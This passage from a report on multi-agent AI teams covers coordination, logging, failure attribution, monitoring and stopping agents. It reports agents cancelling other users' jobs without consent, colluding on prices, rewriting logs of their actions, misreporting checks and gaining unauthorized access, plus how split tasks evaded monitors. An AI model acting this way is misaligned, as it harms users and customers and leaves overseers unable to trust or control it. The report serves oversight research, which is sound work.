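| Testing machines | Share of the best possible value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, one user makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored this request about twice as often as the teams did. The teams also did worse when the request concerned somebody's health, such as a request to eat early because of medication.

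The failures differed, and so did the fixes.

Under the token budget, no agent took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead beat the leaderless team at every size, and a lead told to rank jobs by value beat even the coordinator in teams of four and eight.

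Some of these leads could only give advice. This complicates an argument in *The Agents Called a Truce* that the chief executive in Anthropic's game experiment made no difference because it was only a persona, with no power to cancel work or control a budget. A lead may need less power when the team's main problem is that no one is setting priorities.

For the testing machines, most of the improvement came from telling teams the release manager's priorities. The coordinator merged changes almost perfectly in order of value, while the teams' order matched the value order for at most 49% of pairs. In a small test of five episodes per scenario, teams that knew the priorities and had a lead who dropped the last change at the start reached 97% of the best possible value with either model. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents did about as well when given only the priorities, but Sonnet 5 agents also needed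 an instruction to drop the last change.

A lead was useless for the group orders. The user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent ordered before the message had entered its context. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes to see how many would now succeed:

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
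| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The software blocks the order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The coding agents in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment also read their messages too late. A lead can place an order too early just as any other agent can, and a software check prevents this mistake no matter which agent places the order.

The clinic resembles a hidden-profile task, because the facts that make a case urgent sometimes reached different agents in separate calls. GPT-5.6 Sol teams succeeded 92.8% of the time when one call contained all the facts and 56.9% when the facts were scattered. But in 57% of the scattered cases that Opus 5 teams missed, the agent that last acted for the patient had all the facts and still didn't move a routine appointment to make room. The best set of instructions told agents not to settle for offering urgent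 patients alternatives, to act on what other callers report, and to book before ending the call. It raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both figures are higher than the coordinators' scores, but the coordinators didn't have these instructions.

### Why telling agents apart isn't enough

In the bills project, the agents can use a number or a coin toss to choose who writes the file reader, because the user doesn't care whether it is A or B. The three migrating agents could easily have told one another apart too, and letting the lowest number win would have ended their conflict in a minute, but it would have overruled two users without a reason they had accepted. When agents act for different people, the division of labor also determines whose wishes count, and the agents can't work that out from labels or from the scene.

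GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent to free up tokens, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Opus 5 agents never did so. Episodes with such takeovers usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, because the score measures the total value of finished work. A higher total does not make up for the harm to users who lost their jobs' results.

Agreement among the agents isn't a sufficient test either, because agents can coordinate very well at their customers' expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each for its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those that couldn't communicate directly still matched one another's prices to the penny by using the public listings.

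A single coordinator avoids some of this, but only if everyone is willing to share their requests and information with it. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that schedule meetings for different people and must decide what to reveal about the person they represent. A coordinator also still needs a rule for whose request comes first, because an agent with several users has to deal with private contexts, distinct roles and conflicting objectives (*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*).

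The priorities that helped the programmers' agents came from a release manager, who has the authority to decide what goes into a release. A clinic can set the rules for its own calendar, and friends who order together can agree on a spending cap beforehand. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces often have no such person or rule. The right person for the three migrating agents to ask was the program's owner, who might not have been any of the three users.

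## Finding out who did what, and being able to stop it

The program's owner could have settled the dispute over its language, but only after hearing about it. Anyone who oversees a team needs a current record of who owns which part, reasons they can check, a chance to step in before any irreversible action, and a way to halt the whole team.

Suppose the bills program now has thousands of users, and ten agents, A to J, maintain it. D looks into a failed import and leaves a note that the files the program can't read are leftovers and safe to delete. In fact they are the bills of customers whose bank has changed its format. G reads the note and writes a job that deletes unreadable files every night. H reviews the code, finds that it matches its description, and approves it. The software merges the change, and that night the job deletes the bills of several hundred households.

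The tests pass and the job runs as written, so no error message appears. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often end without an explicit error. The supervisor probably learns of the loss from an angry customer and has to work backward to find the cause.

### What each way of dividing work leaves behind

How far the supervisor gets depends on how the ten agents divided their work.

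| Mechanism | Record | What it shows about the deletion | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding | Announcements, bids, awards, reports | C awarded the cleanup to G and the review to H | D's part, unless C copied the note into the award |
| Task board | Claims with names and times | G claimed "clean up unreadable files" | Who wanted the cleanup, and why |
| Free conversation | Transcript | D told G that the files were leftovers | A clear owner |
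| Shared workspace | File history | D's note, G's exact lines, H's approval | What D looked at before writing the note |
| Training | Model weights | Nothing about this run | Everything specific to this run |

Awards are the clearest record of who ordered what, provided that software collects them from all the managers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends logging every delegation under the A2A standard, with the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorization, the time and the outcome. Its sample log entry also has a field for the parent task, so software can trace a chain of subcontracts back to the start. D may not appear in that chain, because leaving a note doesn't create a contract.

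Claims on a board can be short-lived. Carlini's agents deleted theirs when they finished, so the file history was the only evidence of who had held which task. A file history shows exactly what changed and which account made each change. If all ten agents save their work through one account, the supervisor can't tell from the history which of them wrote the cleanup.

A transcript is the most likely place to find an agent's reason for doing something, but an agent's account of its work can be wrong. Some of the paired coding agents reported checks that weren't in the merged code.

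Weights are the least useful record for finding out which copy of a model did what, because ten copies all share the same weights. The supervisor could rerun the model, say 100 times, from the moment G read the note. If it writes the deletion job in 60 of those runs, replacing G with another copy would not have helped much. But to run this test, the supervisor would need an ordinary log of what G had in its context.

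### What kind of failure it was

In 2025 Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a widely used classification of such failures. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's summary, Cemri's team analyzed more than 1,600 transcripts from seven frameworks and found 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as unclear instructions or roles; misalignment between agents, such as a breakdown in communication; and gaps in checking the result. About 79% of the failures came from specification and coordination rather than the limits of the underlying model.

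The deletion fits all three groups. Nobody had told the agents which data they could delete, G took D's guess for a fact, and H compared the code with its description but not with the files. A figure like 79% therefore depends on which cause the analyst counts. It also doesn't rule out that better models would help, since a more careful model might have opened one of the files before deleting them all. Separately, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that a builder can't use MAST to predict which failures a particular design will produce.

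The transcripts behind MAST came from systems whose agents shared a workspace and a program that directed them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST's categories with failures among agents that have separate owners and private information. Some of MAST's failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't arise among these agents. Others mean something different, because the same act can be faithful to one owner and fail another. For example, if agents agree to drop a user's instructions, that might be a success under a classification based only on teamwork.

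### Which agent and which step

To repair the team, the supervisor also has to know where the failure began. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give this a precise meaning. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run:

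$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z(\tau) = 1,\; Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

By this definition, D's note is the decisive error. H could have prevented the loss too, and a stricter review may be the better fix, because it would also catch bad notes from other agents. A builder who finds the decisive error may therefore still not know where to put a safeguard.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the failures, almost half an hour each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could identify the responsible agent and the exact step where the error occurred, either by reading the whole log at once or by judging one step at a time.

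*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later used the same failures to test a method that works out which steps relied on which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one case, a team had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved the right table, but another overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it, and the team answered five instead of six. The method correctly identified the second agent's oversight as the cause of the wrong answer.

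| Method | Model | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | GPT-4o | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Whole log at once | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| One step at a time | GLM-5.2 | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The two studies average their results slightly differently, but the differences in finding the step are too large for that to matter. With the old methods, the newer model found the step about twice as often, and DeFA nearly doubled the rate again. The best of the other recent methods also achieved part of that second gain, reaching 43.5% with the same model.

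In the original tests, the methods' accuracy at identifying the exact step where the error occurred fell to nearly zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps, and a team of ten could produce that many steps in minutes. The methods were more reliable when their results were combined over all the failures of one five-agent system, where each correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A supervisor can therefore learn which position in a team needs work even if the verdict on a single failure is unreliable.

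DeFA did even better on a sample from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where it found the agent at fault in 85.4% of cases and the step in 80.3%. According to *ReCast* (2026), each of the benchmark's 12,326 failed runs was made by inserting an error into a successful run. It is therefore certain which agent and step caused each failure, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

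Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that a simple word-counting program could identify 95% to 100% of the faulty steps in two of the systems in Who&When Pro. The program looked at each step in isolation, whereas a person would find most of these errors by comparing steps. On one of the two systems, GPT-4.1 found only 58.8%. On another benchmark, a similar program found 65.7% of inserted errors but 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both kinds. The failures in Who&When arose naturally, so DeFA's 52.7% is the safer guide to what a supervisor can expect.

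### What a log has to contain

These methods all need a log with enough detail. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, simulated workflows that had to update one record, such as a customer's order. In the faulty runs, one component chose the wrong record early on, the workflow updated that record several steps later, and a final check found the mismatch. Five models then had to name the step where the error began.

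With the full log, the models found the failure's origin between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the model. When Zhu and Pu cut the logs down to the generic fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software, the models still noticed nearly every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. Removing only the content of the decision, meaning which record the component had chosen, lowered this rate to zero. The faulty runs came in pairs that looked identical without this content, so no method could have been right more than half the time.

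When a log didn't contain enough evidence to identify the origin, the correct response was to say so. Two of the five models named a single origin every time, even when the prompt told them to answer only if the evidence allowed it. A supervisor who asks a model which agent caused the deletion may get a confident answer that has no basis in the log.

The textbook's sample entry for A2A has fields for the skill used, the outcome, the duration and an error code, but none for what the agent decided or why. For the bills program, it would show that G completed a cleanup task successfully. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for logging all of each component's inputs and outputs, plus the time and identifiers for the session, the user and the component. It suggests keeping these logs for a default period, and longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe.

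Complete logs of the bills program would also contain the customers' bank data. To protect sensitive data like this, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes allowing redacted logs in incident reports, with fuller versions for investigators who need them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, also discusses their implications for privacy and the concentration of power.

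Each agent needs its own identifier, because a supervisor can't tell from the model's name in a log entry which of ten copies acted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each instance a lasting identifier linked to the person or organization it works for. The number that breaks ties among identical agents could also serve as the identifier, if the software attaches it to every action and the agents can't change it.

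Agents shouldn't be able to change the logs either. *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Morris, 2026) reports that the agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI rewrote the record of their actions to make it look better.

### Named roles or recorded actions

Even good logs often fail to identify the decisive step, so one option is to settle responsibility beforehand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends attaching accountability to roles, owners and approval authorities fixed in advance, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive actor after the fact. If H's role is to approve every deletion of customer data, the supervisor knows at once that this approval failed, without first finding D's note.

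The opposing view is that a role shows what an agent was told to do, and agents often do something else. Yang and colleagues call a role prompt a "degenerate case" of the older formal roles because nothing forces the agent to follow it. Some of their teams showed functional collapse even with roles, and the 5,006 role names that Dochkina's agents invented are of little use for working out who did what.

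*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tested agents that turn their subordinates' reports into a final answer. Across eight models and more than 12,000 episodes, these senior agents adopted a planted procedural error in only 2.9% of rulings. But the worst of them followed a majority of generic reviews in 71% of decisions and left out limitations that the witnesses had stated in 65% of the claims they cited. Spelling out the duties in the prompt reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them, and it also changed the agents' behavior in the control conditions. A supervisor could not have detected these failures from the title "senior reviewer" alone.

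The label in a log can also be wrong. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 3.8% of the problems it collected to roles. In most of these cases, the software failed to assign a valid role. In six cases, it stored the wrong role in the log or chat history. One person using the AutoGen framework found that it had recorded messages as the assistant's when they came from the agent standing in for the user.

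The evidence favors using records of actions to find out what happened, but it doesn't weaken the case for deciding in advance which person is accountable. Agent H can't compensate the customers or explain itself to a regulator, and its session may have ended hours ago. The most important assignments are therefore who owns the bills program and who may let agents delete customer data, and neither depends on how well an agent follows its prompt.

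Software can also make roles more reliable. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) proposes a system in which each role is a contract, and software checks every message against it before the message enters the shared conversation. If a message oversteps the role, the agent has to rewrite it and the software checks it again. *ATC* reports better task performance and more consistent roles, with the largest gains in bigger and more varied teams and in tests designed to confuse the roles. D's contract might allow it to report failed imports but not to declare customer data disposable. The system checks only messages, though, so G's code would need a separate check.

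### Checks around each action

Attribution begins only after a run has failed. *CatchBench* (2026) distinguishes it from catching a failure before the run or during it. Only the earlier two could have prevented the bills.

In the 1,000-agent run that Martin describes, a classifier screened actions, an offline monitor provided a further check, and each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. The sandbox's only link to the outside was a gateway that passed on the agent's calls to the model and its requests to the shared code and database. Martin's reason for combining several layers is that no single one is enough to contain a team of agents.

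The deletion might still have gotten past all of them. A sandbox protects the customers' files while G writes the job, but after the merge the job runs on the live system. A classifier that checks one action at a time would check D's note, G's edit to a program and H's approval of a change separately, and none of these looks dangerous on its own. A monitor that read all three together could connect them, but perhaps only after the first night.

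The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group may lack safety properties that each member has, such as being easy to correct or monitor. It cites a case in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because someone had deliberately split harmful tasks among agents. Nobody meant any harm in the bills example, but an ordinary division of labor had the same effect.

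It is also hard to review everything after the fact. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for tests in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access they were not supposed to have. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, and the search found no further cases as serious.

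One person would need about 77 working years to review those 9.2 million transcripts at a minute each. Review at this scale has to rely on models, which may share the agents' blind spots.

Limits on the damage a mistake can do work even if no one recognizes the mistake. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. If the live system had kept deleted files for 30 days, G's job would have been only an inconvenience, however confident D was.

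If a step can't be made reversible, a person can approve it, provided there are few such steps. Jiang and Lysenko's factory merged about 35 changes a day, which is a lot to review carefully. But if one change in 50 can destroy data, only about five a week need close attention. Someone still has to identify those five, and a rule based on what the code can do is safer than one based on its author's description.

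### Stopping the team

A stop order sent as an ordinary message may be read too late. The paired coding agents often left messages unread, and no evidence suggests that they would read a supervisor's order much more reliably. Closing a task board prevents new claims, but the agents keep working on the tasks they already hold. A termination message in the Contract Net is more effective because it also ends the subcontracts, but it reaches only the agents under that contract.

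Cutting off something every agent needs is more reliable. In Martin's setup, closing the gateway would disconnect all 1,000 agents from the model, the code and the database at once, whether or not they cooperated. The supervisor also has to stop whatever restarts the agents. Carlini's agents ran in a loop, so ending a session would only have started a new agent.

Even then, G's job would run again the next night, because it no longer depends on G. Stopping everything has to include the scheduled jobs, access keys and outside contractors the team has set up, and the supervisor can find these only if the team's records list them.

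Speed matters as much as reach. Anthropic points out that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. The job could delete several hundred files in seconds, long before anyone read an alert. An automatic limit would help more than an alert, such as pausing any job after 20 deletions until a person allows it to continue. Twenty households would still lose their bills, but the software would notify the supervisor that night.
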